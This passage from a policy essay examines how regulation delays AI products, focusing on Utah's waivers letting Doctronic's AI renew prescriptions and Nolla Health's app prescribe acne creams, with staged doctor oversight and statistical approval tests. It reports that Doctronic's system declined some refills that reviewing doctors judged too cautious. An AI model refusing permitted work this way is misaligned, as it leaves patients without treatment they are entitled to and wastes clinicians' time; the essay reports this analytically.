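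The cases do show that companies will withhold AI from a very large market when they consider its laws uncertain or expensive to follow. A sufficiently vague AI safety law could have the same effect. The harm from a delay also depends on the value of the product. In January 2025 Apple suspended Apple Intelligence's summaries of news alerts because some were false, including one about a murder suspect that appeared under the BBC's name. European iPhone owners had gone without several convenient features, but also without at least one that was faulty. For most of them, the five-month wait was a nuisance rather than a threat to their health.

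### AI prescribing in Utah

Delay is more likely to cause serious harm in medicine. American law generally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs, and an AI system can't obtain a licence however well it performs. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that proponents want to update these laws, which have been the basis of American medicine for more than a century. The laws affect AI more like New York's requirement for a human in the car than like California's driving permits, which companies can obtain for driverless cars.

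Utah can waive such rules for one company at a time. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the profession must both sign the agreement, which lasts up to 12 months. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state does this because old rules can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm they were meant to prevent. The federal foot-brake rule for cars is a good example of this problem.

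The first medical waiver went to Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state promised not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against the system and set aside several rules on remote medical care. The law was plainly holding the service back, because the company had a product ready and launched it in January 2026, within three months of signing.

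A patient who wants a refill proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system compares this with a national pharmacy database, asks about the patient's health, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It covers 191 common drugs but no controlled substances, and it can't change a dose.

Under the waiver, doctors had to review every refill the AI handled in the first phase, and they were still doing so seven months into the programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. During the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28 percent, and the doctors agreed with 69 percent of these refusals and considered the rest too cautious.

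The first doctor therefore agreed with the system in about 85 percent of all cases. In more than half of the disagreements, the doctor thought the system was too cautious, which wastes a doctor's time but is unlikely to hurt a patient. A second doctor accepted most of the disputed renewals, so in about 2 percent of all cases the system recommended a renewal that neither doctor endorsed. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

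Utah also made the next phase harder to reach. Doctronic originally needed 250 refills in total before its AI could send prescriptions directly to pharmacies. It now needs 250 in each group of drugs, as well as the state's approval. The change was sensible, since a good record with blood-pressure pills is weak evidence that the AI can handle antidepressants. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. But part of the wait for unsupervised refills now comes from a rule that Utah tightened after the launch.

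In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. They wrote that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who renew drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Unlike much of the opposition to robotaxis, their letter gave safety reasons and didn't mention jobs. They also complained that the board had learned of the programme only after its launch.

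The state kept the pilot going and replied, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that doctors were still checking every recommendation, as TechTarget reports. The board was right about consultation, and the state has since set up a working group with it. The case for suspension was weaker while doctors were reviewing every refill, because patients then had roughly the same protection as they would have had without the AI.

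Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines properly, and that trouble getting prescriptions filled causes about 30 percent of the problem. That would be 37,500 deaths a year, about as many as die on American roads. But he includes people who can't afford their drugs, whom faster refills would not help, and he is not a neutral source. Even if his estimate is several times too high, delay could do far more harm in medicine than it does with today's few thousand robotaxis. Bad refills could also do more harm, since a system with an undetected fault could repeat it for patients across the country.

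In October 2026, Utah went a step further and let an AI write first prescriptions. Nolla Health's app asks adults about their medical history, scans the face from five angles, and can prescribe creams and gels for mild or moderate acne. The pilot lasts one year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Oversight loosens in stages, as ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes:

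| Patients | Minimum time | What doctors check | Nearest equivalent for a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | 4 weeks | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | A safety driver |
| Up to 500 | 8 weeks | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | No driver, but engineers study every trip |
| After that | – | A tenth of prescriptions each month, and every side effect or referral | No driver, with spot checks |

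To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Even if it enrolled its first patient on October 5, the day of the announcement, it can't reach the last stage before December 28.

The pilot also has something like an operational design domain. The app can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. After a severe adverse event or a critical system failure, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having doctors approve everything. Patients can still get treatment then, whereas passengers lose their rides when a regulator suspends a robotaxi service.

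The agreement test is reasonably good at screening out a poor system. An AI that agreed with doctors 90 percent of the time would have only about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 percent agreement over 100 cases, while one that agreed 98 percent of the time would almost certainly pass. The test for serious harm is much weaker. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the state can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below 3 percent. If none of the first 500 does, that limit falls to 0.6 percent.

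Such weak evidence is acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm and which a patient can stop using, but it would not be for flecainide. Utah's general policy likewise requires more evidence when a mistake would do more damage or be harder to undo. Another of the state's pilots requires more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy).

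While doctors approve every prescription, the main cost of oversight is their time. Suppose a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends five minutes on each review. Two reviews then cost $25 per prescription, or five months of Nolla's $4.99 subscription. If one doctor reviews only every tenth prescription, the average cost falls to $1.25. Like a safety driver's wages, the cost of full review is one a company could bear for 100 customers but not for 100,000. If oversight never loosened, it would therefore limit the service almost as much as a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a human who has to approve every decision may become a rubber stamp.

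Utah's approach has one clear advantage over California's handling of Waymo's freeway ban. Nolla knows what agreement rate it must reach, while the California DMV has not announced how rarely Waymo's cars must enter closed lanes. Waymo's problem is harder to measure, but a published standard would help the company plan and let outsiders judge whether the regulator was fair.

It is less clear who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake. Michelle Mello of Stanford found Doctronic's contract unclear on this, according to TechTarget. Utah says that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription, that the company must have insurance or cover its own losses, that patients can still sue, and that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. But in the Doctronic agreement, the state agrees not to discipline doctors whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Those doctors can't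 lose their licences over a bad refill, so they have less reason to check that the system works.

Federal law could still be an obstacle. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's does. The company's executives would not tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but that could change.

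Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services outright. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train for years to get a licence. Utah's waivers put off the decision about standards. The state can extend each waiver twice, for a year at a time, and after three years the service has to stop unless the legislature or the licensing agency has changed the rule.
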